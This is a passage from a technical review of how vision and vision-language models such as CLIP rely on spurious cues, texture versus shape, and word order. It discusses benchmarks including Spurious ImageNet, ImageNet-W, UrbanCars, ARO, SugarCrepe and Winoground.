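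The test may exaggerate the benefit of pretraining. A photo was included in Spurious ImageNet only if it fooled at least two of four ImageNet classifiers, so the set is probably hardest for models like those four, much as CounterAnimal is for CLIP. The test also can't reveal cues that CLIP learned from the web but that are absent from ImageNet.

### Different models fail on the same classes

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, compared 89 models using photographs that ImageNet already contains. They also began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. People judged the five most important internal features for each class and marked 630 of the 5,000 as spurious, across 357 classes. The team then ranked the photos in each class by how strongly they show its spurious features:

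spuriosity(x) = average over i of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here rᵢ(x) is how strongly photo x activates spurious feature i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation within the class. A photo of an otter in rippling water gets a high value, and a photo of an otter on land gets a low one. The spurious gap is the difference in accuracy between a class's ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test photos.

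All 89 models did worse without the cues, with accuracy 10 to 30% lower. The variance in these gaps was 3.1 times larger between classes than between models. The average correlation between two models' class gaps was 0.69, which means one model's gaps predict about half of the variance in another's. If one model struggles with otters on land, most others probably do too. Chance probably lowers the correlation, because there were only ten photos at each end of the ranking. But some low-ranked photos may be hard for every model for reasons other than the missing cue, which would raise it.

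The team concludes that a model's training data matter far more than how it learns. However, almost all the models had trained on ImageNet, so the comparison mainly shows that architecture and training method make little difference when the data stay the same. The zero-shot CLIP models, which had not trained on ImageNet, are more informative. They had the highest effective robustness, and their gaps correlated least with those of other models. When the team used ImageNet labels to train a linear classifier on top of the unchanged CLIP encoder, effective robustness dropped significantly, so some of the reliance on ImageNet's cues must come from the final classifier.

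Wang and colleagues also argue that collecting more data wouldn't help, because the cues would remain just as correlated with the classes. They didn't test this by varying the size of the training set, but they did retrain the final layer of five models on two small sets of equal size, each with 100 photos from each of the 357 classes. Retraining on photos with low spuriosity brought the gap below 5% and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3%, whereas retraining on random photos didn't close the gap.

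### Four kinds of failure inside CLIP

*From What to How* looked for unexpected cues in CLIP. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's image vector as a sum of a few components out of 30,000. Many of these components correspond to something recognisable, such as a car logo. The researchers then estimated how much each component adds to the similarity between an image and a class name. For each class, they flagged a component if its contribution to a high-scoring image from another class was more than three standard deviations above its usual contribution for that class.

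After inspecting the flagged components by hand, they sorted the failures into four kinds. The last column shows how much a fuller description of the class raised the AUC for separating real examples from the misleading images:

| Kind of failure | Cases | Gain from a fuller description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous words, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.135 |
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.060 |
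| Writing in the image | 21 | +0.068 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | −0.001 |

Two thirds of the failures come from the class name and are mostly unrelated to spurious features. Better wording reduces those failures but does not help with spurious correlations.

Larger CLIP models had a higher AUC, but the evidence for an effect of size is weaker than it looks. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 were trained on the same data, but ViT-H/14 was trained on a different dataset. The test also uses failures found with ViT-B/16, which probably makes that model look worse than the others.

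The improvement is consistent with the CounterAnimal and COVAR results, in which backgrounds caused about the same share of errors in larger models as in smaller ones. Larger models can get a better AUC by recognising objects better, without giving less weight to the cue. Suppose that a feeder adds 0.05 to the similarity with "hummingbird" in both a small and a large model, while a bird adds 0.04 in the small one and 0.08 in the large one. The small model ranks an empty feeder above a bird without a feeder, and the large model ranks the bird higher.

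Although linear classifiers trained on CLIP's vectors handled ambiguous names and writing better than zero-shot classification did, they were again more vulnerable to spurious correlations. For example, a linear classifier trained on a dermatology version of CLIP had learned to treat a red tint as a sign that a skin lesion wasn't melanoma. When the researchers made the photos redder, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%.

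### Watermarks on cartons

Some spurious cues remain in web data however large the dataset is. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many ImageNet training photos of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, which names a carton factory or its contact person. The test photos of cartons have no watermark, and a ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% across all classes.

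The team built ImageNet-W by adding a transparent Chinese watermark to every ImageNet test photo. A model that relies on the watermark should become less accurate overall, because it mistakes other objects for cartons, and more accurate on cartons:

| Model | Training data | Change, all classes | Change, cartons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | −6.2 points | +34 points |
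| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | −4.4 points | +12 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | −4.9 points | +12 points |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | −3.6 points | +16 points |

The CLIP models lose much less accuracy overall, and they hardly ever mistake other objects for cartons. The watermark raised the average probability of "carton" by 7.56 percentage points for the ResNet-50 and by at most 0.03 for the CLIP models. It still helps the CLIP models recognise real cartons, probably because LAION also contains watermarked carton photos, which the team found. The benefit was no smaller for ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B than for ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M. It rose from 12 to 16 points, but that is a difference of only two of the 50 carton photos in the test, so it isn't evidence of an increase.

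The choice of watermark makes the ResNet-50 look especially bad. The supplement to the conference version, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), reports that Chinese numerals lowered the model's accuracy by 6.1 points and the English word "shortcut" by 6.4, compared with 26.6 for the Chinese text in ImageNet-W. The team chose that text because its effect was so large. The contrast between the ResNet-50 and CLIP would probably be smaller with another watermark.

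### When one cue stands in for another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars to test whether reducing a model's reliance on one spurious feature increases its reliance on another. Each image shows a car, a background and a second object, and the task is to tell city cars such as sedans from country cars such as pickup trucks. In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the second object, such as a fire hydrant for city cars or a cow for country cars. Only 20 of the 8,000 training images have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

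The table shows how far accuracy falls for a ResNet-50 when the cues don't match the car. Just Train Twice is a method that trains a first model briefly, then trains a second one with more weight on the first one's mistakes:

| Training method | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Just Train Twice, one pass for the first model | 8.1 points | 13.3 points | 37.6 points |
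| Just Train Twice, two passes for the first model | 23.3 points | 5.3 points | 52.1 points |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 points | 2.7 points | 5.9 points |

Just Train Twice reduced reliance on one cue but increased reliance on the other, and which one fell depended on how long the first model had trained. The team's own method, Last Layer Ensemble, avoided this, but its users must know in advance what kinds of cue to look for, because it trains a separate final layer for each kind on images in which that cue has been altered.

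The first row matters most for tests of large models. The standard model seems fairly robust when only one cue is misleading, because the other still points to the right answer. When both are misleading, its accuracy falls to 28.4%, which is worse than guessing. Similarly, a CLIP model that does well on unusual backgrounds could be relying on another cue that the test didn't change.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) repeated the UrbanCars test with a ResNet-50 and found much the same pattern for standard training, with drops of 8.3 and 10.1 points when one cue was wrong and 61.4 points when both were. Several newer methods that don't need cue labels still lost between 45 and 59 points when both cues were wrong. A version of the paper's own method that uses a hand-made list lost nothing.

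These experiments change the training method, so they don't show that scaling up a model has the same side effect. The closest parallel among CLIP models is patch size, where gains on backgrounds seemed to come with more errors from written words.

### What the averages hide

A mean over many classes can rise while some classes don't improve at all. Suppose a test has 100 classes, and a larger model raises the AUC from 0.85 to 0.95 for 90 of them but leaves the other ten at 0.5. The mean rises from 0.815 to 0.905, although the model still does no better than chance on those ten, for example at telling a flag from a flagpole.

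Neuhaus and colleagues found that some classes, including "flagpole" and "bakery", could have an AUC as low as 0.5 even after pretraining on ImageNet-21k and tuning on ImageNet. For "puck", the AUC was 0.69, and the model labelled all 75 photos without a puck as "puck". The puck is often tiny or invisible in ImageNet's photos, so the model had learned to recognise ice hockey players.

Even a high AUC for a single class can be misleading, because it measures only how the model ranks images. A ConvNeXt-L with an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" still gave that label to more than 70% of photos that showed handwriting and no quill. It was slightly less confident in the label for those photos than for photos of real quills.

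Averaging the spurious gap also hides failures because some gaps are negative. In the rankings by Wang and colleagues, 15.7% of classes had lower accuracy when the cue was present. Photos of car wheels that also showed the car's body were 54.2% less likely to get the right label, presumably because the models named the car instead. Negative gaps cancel out positive ones, so a model can have a small average gap and still depend heavily on cues.

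## Do models trained on more data recognise objects by shape, as people do?

Models trained on more data are usually better at recognising objects in images whose texture is distorted or missing, and the largest vision transformers classify objects by shape rather than texture almost as often as people do. But more data doesn't reliably lead models to make the same mistakes as people. Changing the training images without adding more can also increase a model's reliance on shape nearly as much as using more data.

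### A cat with elephant skin

The standard test for texture comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat in a photo the skin texture of an elephant while keeping the cat's outline. For the resulting image, a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its top three answers didn't include a cat.

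The team made 1,280 such cue-conflict images from 16 classes, such as bear, bottle and truck. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape, counting only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

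Suppose a model classifies 1,200 images, naming the shape's class 300 times, the texture's class 600 times and another class 300 times. Its shape bias is 300 / 900, or 33%. A model with 30 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 1,110 other answers also has a shape bias of 33%, so shape bias is hard to interpret without the share of answers that match either cue.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, scored between 17.2% and 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

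A model that identifies elephants only by their skin would mistake a cat in an elephant-patterned coat for an elephant and fail to recognise an elephant in a bronze sculpture. Its reliance on texture is therefore spurious in the same sense as reliance on the grass behind a cow. Unlike grass, though, texture is part of the animal, and it is sometimes the best evidence available, as with the stripes that distinguish a zebra from a horse.

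Training on ImageNet does little to make a model learn more than texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from small squares of the image. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, the network's top five answers included the right class for 70.0% of ImageNet's test images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

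The team then created Stylized-ImageNet by replacing the texture of every ImageNet photo with that of a randomly chosen painting. When trained and tested on these images, the BagNet reached 10.0% accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Training on Stylized-ImageNet also raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture and the number of images stayed the same, so the increase must come from breaking the link between texture and class.

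Training only on stylised images made the network less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photos (60.2%, against 76.1% for the standard version). Training on both stylised and ordinary images and then tuning on ImageNet brought accuracy back up to 76.7%. The network trained only on stylised images also did better than the standard one on almost every distortion, with blur as the exception.

### Do models and people fail on the same images?

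Shape bias measures which cue a model follows when two conflict, but it doesn't show whether the model finds the same images difficult as people do. For that, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency, which measures how far two observers err on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_exp = p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

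Here p₁ and p₂ are the observers' accuracies, and c_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. c_exp is the share we would expect if their errors were independent.

Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80% of images, and on 80% of images they are either both right or both wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the agreement expected by chance, c_exp, is 0.68. Then κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Both are wrong on 10 of every 100 images, compared with 4 if their errors were independent.

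A κ of 1 means that two observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images, 0 means that they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they agree less often than that. Two wrong answers count as agreement even if one observer said "clock" and the other "bear". A high κ is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that two observers use the same strategy.

On cue-conflict images and line drawings, people and standard ImageNet networks agreed about as much as expected by chance (κ close to zero). The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another, despite having different architectures.

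Shared training data may explain this. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared a ResNet-50 with VGG-16, a different architecture trained on the same ImageNet photos, and found a κ of 0.68 on line drawings. Between that ResNet-50 and another trained on Stylized-ImageNet, κ was 0.10. On silhouettes the two values were close (0.71 and 0.67), so the pattern is not equally strong for every kind of image. But it fits the idea that different networks learn the same shortcuts from the same images.

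### What more data changed

The 2021 study is also the broadest comparison of models with people. The team collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of images. Five sets contained sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and stylised images. The other twelve contained images with distortions such as noise, blur, low contrast, rotation and false colours. The team gave the same images to 52 models, including 24 standard ImageNet networks, several models trained on between 14 and 940 million images, and OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP.

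Training on more data had the largest effect on accuracy. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets, although people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds and would probably do better with more time. These are some of the results, averaged over all 17 sets:

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet only | 55.9% | 0.208 |
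| ResNet-50 | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet only | 65.8% | 0.223 |
| ViT-B | 14 million | 66.9% | 0.209 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet only | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |

For all three repeated architectures, accuracy rose with the number of training images, but error consistency with people did not. It was slightly lower for both transformers when they were trained on 14 million images than when they were trained only on ImageNet, and about the same for the ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images as for the one trained on ImageNet. The versions also differ in training method and some details of architecture, so small differences between them may have other causes.

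Geirhos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger data sets make errors more human-like. In a regression over all 52 models, they found a clear effect of data size on accuracy and error consistency. But the regression groups together all data sets larger than ImageNet, so it can't show whether 940 million images are better than 14 million.

Adding parameters without adding data gave similar results. With 14 million training images, tripling the width of a ResNet-101 raised accuracy from 67.2% to 68.2% and lowered error consistency from 0.252 to 0.204.

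The effect of more training data on error consistency with people depended on the type of image. On sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred images, people were more accurate than the models, and the models closest to people in accuracy also made more human-like errors. Models trained on large data sets did considerably better on both accuracy and error consistency. On the other twelve image sets, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

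The five sets where consistency improved all remove texture, weaken it or set it against shape. So more data probably helps models use outlines when texture isn't useful. The stylised images don't fit this explanation, since they also replace the texture but are among the other twelve sets.

The evidence on data size is weakest for shape bias, because the regression did not include it. The team found that several kinds of model had a higher shape bias than standard networks, but none reached the human level. Vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most convolutional networks. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the 2021 results, CLIP training raised shape bias further for vision transformers but not for convolutional networks.

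Adversarial training, which needed no extra photos, produced the clearest trend in shape bias. A ResNet-50's shape bias rose with the strength of the training perturbations. From the weakest setting to the strongest, error consistency also rose, from 0.178 to 0.240, but accuracy on the 17 sets fell from 54.5% to 50.1%. Shape bias can therefore increase while a model becomes less robust, which did not happen in the Stylized-ImageNet experiment.

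CLIP had the highest error consistency of all the models, and the team tried to find out why. Data size alone seems an unlikely explanation, since Noisy Student learned from 300 million images and was less consistent with people than an ordinary ResNet-50. But Noisy Student's training labels came from another model, which could have passed on its own mistakes. Better labels don't seem to be the cause either, because a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with labels chosen by CLIP was no more robust than the usual one. The team found that CLIP's loss helped only in combination with a vision transformer, as CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder also did poorly. Earlier experiments, by contrast, traced CLIP's effective robustness mostly to its training images.

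### The 22-billion-parameter vision transformer

ViT-22B, a Google model, has the highest shape bias of the ordinary classifiers in these studies. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues trained it on about 4 billion images with semi-automatic labels from 30,000 classes (*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, 2023). They then fine-tuned versions of it on ImageNet at 224, 384 and 560 pixels. The 384-pixel version had a shape bias of 87%, compared with 20–30% for most models and 96% for people.

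The team calls this the highest shape bias recorded in a vision model at the time. They also report that the 560-pixel version had the highest error consistency with people and that the 224-pixel version was the most accurate on distorted images. These three results come from versions tuned at different resolutions, so the tuning resolution affects the ways in which a model resembles people.

ViT-22B has far more parameters than most of the models in the 2021 study and was trained on far more images, so its score doesn't show whether size or data raised its shape bias. Neither seems to be necessary for a high score, since the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 81% with about 1.3 million images. Unlike that ResNet-50, ViT-22B got its high shape bias without training on images whose textures researchers had deliberately scrambled, and kept it after tuning on ImageNet, where texture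 is a useful cue.

Architecture can also affect shape bias when the training data stay the same. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports that a convolutional network with very large filters had a much higher shape bias than networks with small filters. Its shape bias was also higher than that of Swin, a transformer that processes images in local windows. This suggests that a network recognises shapes more readily if it can compare distant parts of an image directly.

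### Which of three things is the odd one out?

A model could recognise objects by their shape and still group them differently from people. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, using 1.46 million human judgments. For each judgment, a participant saw three pictures, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and chose the one least like the others.

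To get a model's answer, the team calculated the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for each pair of pictures. If the values are 0.7 for cat and dog, 0.2 for cat and candelabra and 0.1 for dog and candelabra, the cat and dog are the closest pair, so the candelabra is the odd one out. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. Because people disagree about cases like a knife, a table and a candelabra, even a perfect model could match only about 67% of their choices.

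Among models trained on ImageNet, the number of parameters had no visible effect on agreement with people. Architecture also made little difference, but the training objective mattered a lot. Across all models, ImageNet accuracy was almost unrelated to agreement with people (correlation of 0.099).

Training data also mattered. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted each model's vectors with a linear transformation learned from some of the human judgments and tested it on other pictures. A large vision transformer trained on 3 billion images and the CLIP-style models then agreed with 60% to 61.5% of the human judgments, more than models trained on ImageNet did. But the CLIP-style models agreed with people about equally well even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the team doubts that still larger data sets would close the remaining gap.

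That comparison involves only a few models, which also differ in size and training details. The finding about parameters applies to models trained on ImageNet, so it doesn't rule out that size helps when models train on billions of images. A more varied or more natural mix of images doesn't guarantee better agreement either. Models trained on EcoSet, which was designed to match human perception better than ImageNet, agreed with people less.

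### Changing shape bias with a prompt

A model's shape bias can also change. Gavrikov and colleagues gave cue-conflict images to large vision-language models and asked "Which option best describes the image?", followed by the 16 classes. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. A CLIP ViT-L/14, the image encoder in many of these models, scored about 60% by itself.

They then changed the prompt, for example by asking the model to identify the shape or the texture, or by having another language model search for effective wording. The shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in accuracy. The search used the same images as the test, so the prompts it found may work less well on new images.

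Instructions change people's shape bias too. In a control experiment from the 2018 study, participants told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%, compared with 96% under neutral instructions. So neither people nor models can switch completely from one cue to the other when asked.

The encoder evidently passes on information about both shape and texture, since the wording of the prompt alone can change which cue the answer follows. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the language model usually gave nearly all its confidence to one cue. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape class and the texture class were the two most likely answers for only 17.7% of images.

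A larger language model didn't make the answers more shape-based. In three LLaVA-NeXT models that share the same encoder, shape bias was 0.2 points below the encoder's with a 7-billion-parameter language model, 2.7 points below with 13 billion and 3.9 points below with 34 billion. Only the last difference was statistically significant. Most of the models in the study date from 2023 and early 2024, so newer versions may behave differently.

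### Removing cues instead of making them conflict

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test exaggerates the difference between people and networks. They raise three objections to its design:

- Style transfer copies more than texture. The "texture" of a chair can include its colours and parts of its outline.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole image receives more of it.
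- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the objects' silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

They also point out that a network that follows texture when cues conflict may not need texture to recognise ordinary images. They instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the squares. A 3×3 grid mainly destroys an object's overall shape, while a 6×6 grid also breaks up its parts. Twenty people classified the same 800 images by choosing from a list of names, not icons.

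A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy without texture and 83% with the 3×3 grid, but only 28% with the 6×6 grid, where people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, rather than texture.

However, shape and texture weren't removed equally. By the team's own measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, whereas shuffling with a 6×6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates new edges where unrelated squares meet. The network might have lost much more accuracy if the filter had removed texture as thoroughly as shuffling removed shape.

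Both kinds of test show that a standard ImageNet network can recognise objects without using their overall outline, whether we call the cue it uses texture or local shape. BagNets show this too. If the network recognises a cat by its ear, though, that cue isn't spurious in the way that elephant skin on a cat is.

Whether texture is a poor cue also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that models for satellite images relied on texture more than models for everyday photos did, while medical models relied more on colour. Fields and forests may have no characteristic outline, so a preference for shape could make a satellite model worse.

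A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy with the 6×6 grid, more than twice the share that the standard version kept. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from stronger regularisation, more varied changes to the training images and longer training, none of which requires more photos. They report that vision-language models such as CLIP came closest to people overall, but those models differ from the others in data, loss and often architecture.

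## Does scale teach models which word goes with which object?

"The horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" contain the same words, but only the first describes a photograph of a grazing horse. A model that treats a caption as an unordered set of words (a "bag of words") gives both captions the same score. CLIP comes close to doing this, and larger models and training sets have reduced the problem only slowly.

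During training, the caption with the right words is almost always the right caption, so a model can usually match captions to images by their words and ignore how the words fit together. This shortcut fails when word order matters. For example, swapping "horse" and "grass" in "the horse is eating the grass" changes the meaning but keeps the same set of words. Unlike the grass behind a cow, the words are relevant evidence, but they aren't enough to identify the right caption. The same shortcut fails for properties, as when a model can't tell "an orange square and a blue triangle" from "a blue square and an orange triangle". Researchers use the term "binding" for linking each property to its object.

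### Why the contrastive loss doesn't require word order

Suppose CLIP has to pick the true caption for the horse photograph from a batch of 32,768:

1. Nearly all the other captions mention neither horses nor grass, so the model can rule them out by their words.
2. If one caption in 10,000 mentions both, about three rivals remain.
3. Those rivals will usually differ in some other word, such as "girl" or "fence", which again settles the matter.
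4. Only a caption that uses the same words in another order would force the model to use the order, and people rarely write that a horse is being eaten by grass.

Suppose that for one image in 100,000, the training batch also contains a caption with the same words as the correct one in a different order. A model that ignores word order would split its probability between the two captions, so its loss on that image would be ln 2, or about 0.69, instead of nearly zero. Averaged over all images, learning word order would lower the loss by less than 0.00001. Collecting ten times as many images from the same source wouldn't change this, because a batch would be no more likely to contain such a caption. A larger batch would raise that chance only in proportion to its size.

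Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, proposed this explanation. To check it, they shuffled all the words in the captions of COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. The ViT-B/32 CLIP model still ranked a matching caption first for 34.1% of the photographs, compared with 50.3% for the original captions. BLIP fell from 81.4% to 69.0%. They call such losses marginal, which seems to understate CLIP's. A pure bag-of-words model would have lost nothing, so CLIP's text encoder is somewhat sensitive to word order. But models can clearly find one caption among thousands without using word order.

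### The ARO tests and a remedy

The same team built a benchmark called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), which has more than 50,000 cases across four tests. In the relation test, a model sees a crop of a photograph and chooses between captions such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". The attribute test uses pairs like "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". In the other two tests, which use captions from COCO and Flickr30k, the model has to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions.

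Their remedy is to put the missing rivals into the batch. A hard negative is a wrong answer that closely resembles the right one. For each caption, the team made a hard negative by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases. They also added photographs that closely resemble those already in the batch. With N images and 2N captions, each image now has to be matched to its caption in the presence of a reordered rival, so ignoring the order costs up to 0.69 on every image. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on COCO this way and called the result NegCLIP:

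| Test | Guessing | CLIP | CLIP fine-tuned without hard negatives | NegCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relations | 50% | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| COCO word order | 20% | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Flickr30k word order | 20% | 59% | 50% | 91% |

The gains are large, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75% to 72%. But the relation score is an average in which each relation counts equally, and the results for single relations are much less even:

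| Relation | CLIP | NegCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| wearing | 47% | 99% |
| riding | 71% | 98% |
| sitting on | 58% | 97% |
| in front of | 54% | 75% |
| behind | 56% | 29% |
| to the left of | 49% | 50% |
| to the right of | 49% | 50% |

NegCLIP improved most on relations where the reversed caption is absurd, such as "the shirt is wearing the man." It still performs at chance on left and right, where both captions are equally plausible, and those two relations make up about two thirds of the test cases. COCO's captions may seldom mention left and right, which could also explain part of this difference. The results for "in front of" and "behind" would fit a model that simply prefers the caption that names the foreground object first.

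### Passing the test without the image

A model can score well on ARO by rejecting captions that sound odd. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker, neither of which sees the image. At least one of them beat all 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks from ARO and two similar benchmarks. Vera scored 82.6% on ARO's attribute test, where the best CLIP model scored 63.4%. The grammar checker scored 74.3% on COCO word order, against 44.9% for the best CLIP model.

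To remove these giveaways, the team built a new benchmark, SugarCrepe, from COCO's images and captions:

1. They asked ChatGPT to change each caption into a wrong but sensible one by replacing, swapping or adding something. For example, "a girl in a pink shirt holding a blue umbrella" becomes "a girl in a blue shirt holding a pink umbrella".
2. They checked by hand that the new caption really was wrong for the image.
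3. They calculated how much each text-only model preferred the right caption, and discarded examples until these preferences were balanced. If Vera favoured the right caption by some margin in 30 examples and the wrong one by the same margin in 10, they kept 10 of each.

This left 7,512 examples, on which both text-only models score about 50%. The team balanced the examples only for plausibility and grammar, and acknowledges that other giveaways may remain.

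They then fine-tuned CLIP with three kinds of hard negative and compared each version with CLIP fine-tuned on ordinary captions. For the older style of test, they used the rules of the earlier benchmarks to make wrong captions for the same COCO images. The gains are in percentage points:

| Hard negatives in training | Gain on the same kind of older test | Gain on SugarCrepe |
| --- | --- | --- |
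| Replaced words | 17 | 4 |
| Swapped words | 26 | 5 |
| Added "no" or "not" | 38 | less than 1 |

(SugarCrepe has no negated captions, so the last row uses its examples with added words.) Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains came mostly from learning to recognise badly made captions. In other words, training meant to remove one shortcut taught the model another. The best version still scored 76.2% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, compared with 63.3% for the original CLIP and 99.5% for people. Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO accounted for more than half of the gain over CLIP.

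### More parameters and more images

SugarCrepe also allows a comparison of scale. When a wrong caption replaces an object with a new one, a bag-of-words model can spot the new word. When it swaps two objects or two attributes, the words stay the same, so the model needs binding:

| Model | Training data | Replaced object | Swapped objects | Swapped attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp, 13 million samples | 56.9% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
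| ViT-B/32 | DataComp, 128 million samples | 77.0% | 57.7% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp, 1 billion samples | 92.7% | 56.1% | 57.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 13 billion samples | 95.5% | 65.0% | 66.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 96.5% | 67.5% | 73.1% |
| ViT-g/14 | LAION-2B | 95.8% | 63.0% | 71.2% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 96.7% | 62.2% | 74.9% |
| People | | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Accuracy at recognising a replaced object rises from little better than guessing to nearly perfect. Accuracy on swapped captions also improves, but far more slowly. Among the three LAION models, which share their data and patch size, having about 2.6 times as many parameters made no clear difference. The swapped-object test has only 246 examples, so the standard error is about three points and the fall from 67.5% to 62.2% may be chance.

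Results for OpenAI's models are similar. Going from ResNet-50 to a version with six times as many parameters left accuracy on swapped objects at 61.8% and lowered accuracy on swapped attributes from 68.5% to 66.7%. However, Hsieh and colleagues found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better on swaps, with a correlation of 0.78 for objects. The weakest DataComp models probably account for much of this correlation, since the smallest is near chance on everything.

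The source of the training images may matter more than the size of the model. A ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B scored 71.0% on swapped attributes, while OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 scored 62.3%. But the LAION model also has a different text encoder, which could explain some of the gap.

On ARO's relation test, scale made no difference at all. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 51.1%, the ViT-bigG/14 trained on LAION-2B scored 51.6%, and the largest DataComp model scored 48.5%. (The 59% for ViT-B/32 above is higher probably because Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave every relation equal weight, which reduces the influence of left and right.)

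Winoground avoids the problem of odd captions in a different way. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, asked four experts to write 400 pairs of captions with the same words in a different order, and to find a photograph for each caption. One pair is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". If s(C, I) is a model's score for a caption and an image, the text score counts a pair as correct only if

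s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁)

A text-only model gets zero on the text score because it prefers the same caption for both photographs. The image score tests whether the model finds the right photograph for each caption, and the group score requires both. A model that scored caption-photograph pairs at random would get 25% on the text and image scores and about 17% on the group score.

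None of the twelve kinds of model tested did much better than chance, although their training sets ranged from about 30,000 images to CLIP's 400 million. Only one model got the pairing right on the lightbulb example, and by a tiny margin. Two older models, VSE++ and VSRN, were trained with a loss that concentrates on the most confusing wrong caption in each batch. They did no better than the others, as we would expect if ordinary batches rarely contain a reordered version of the correct caption.

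Word order isn't the only reason models score low on Winoground. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. The test also has only 400 examples, so it is better for detecting a general weakness than for measuring small differences between models.

### More samples or more combinations?

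A different mix of images might help even if more images from the same source don't. Uselis and colleagues found that their models gained much more from new combinations than from extra images. They point out that even LAION-400M has few or no captions for many plausible pairs, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

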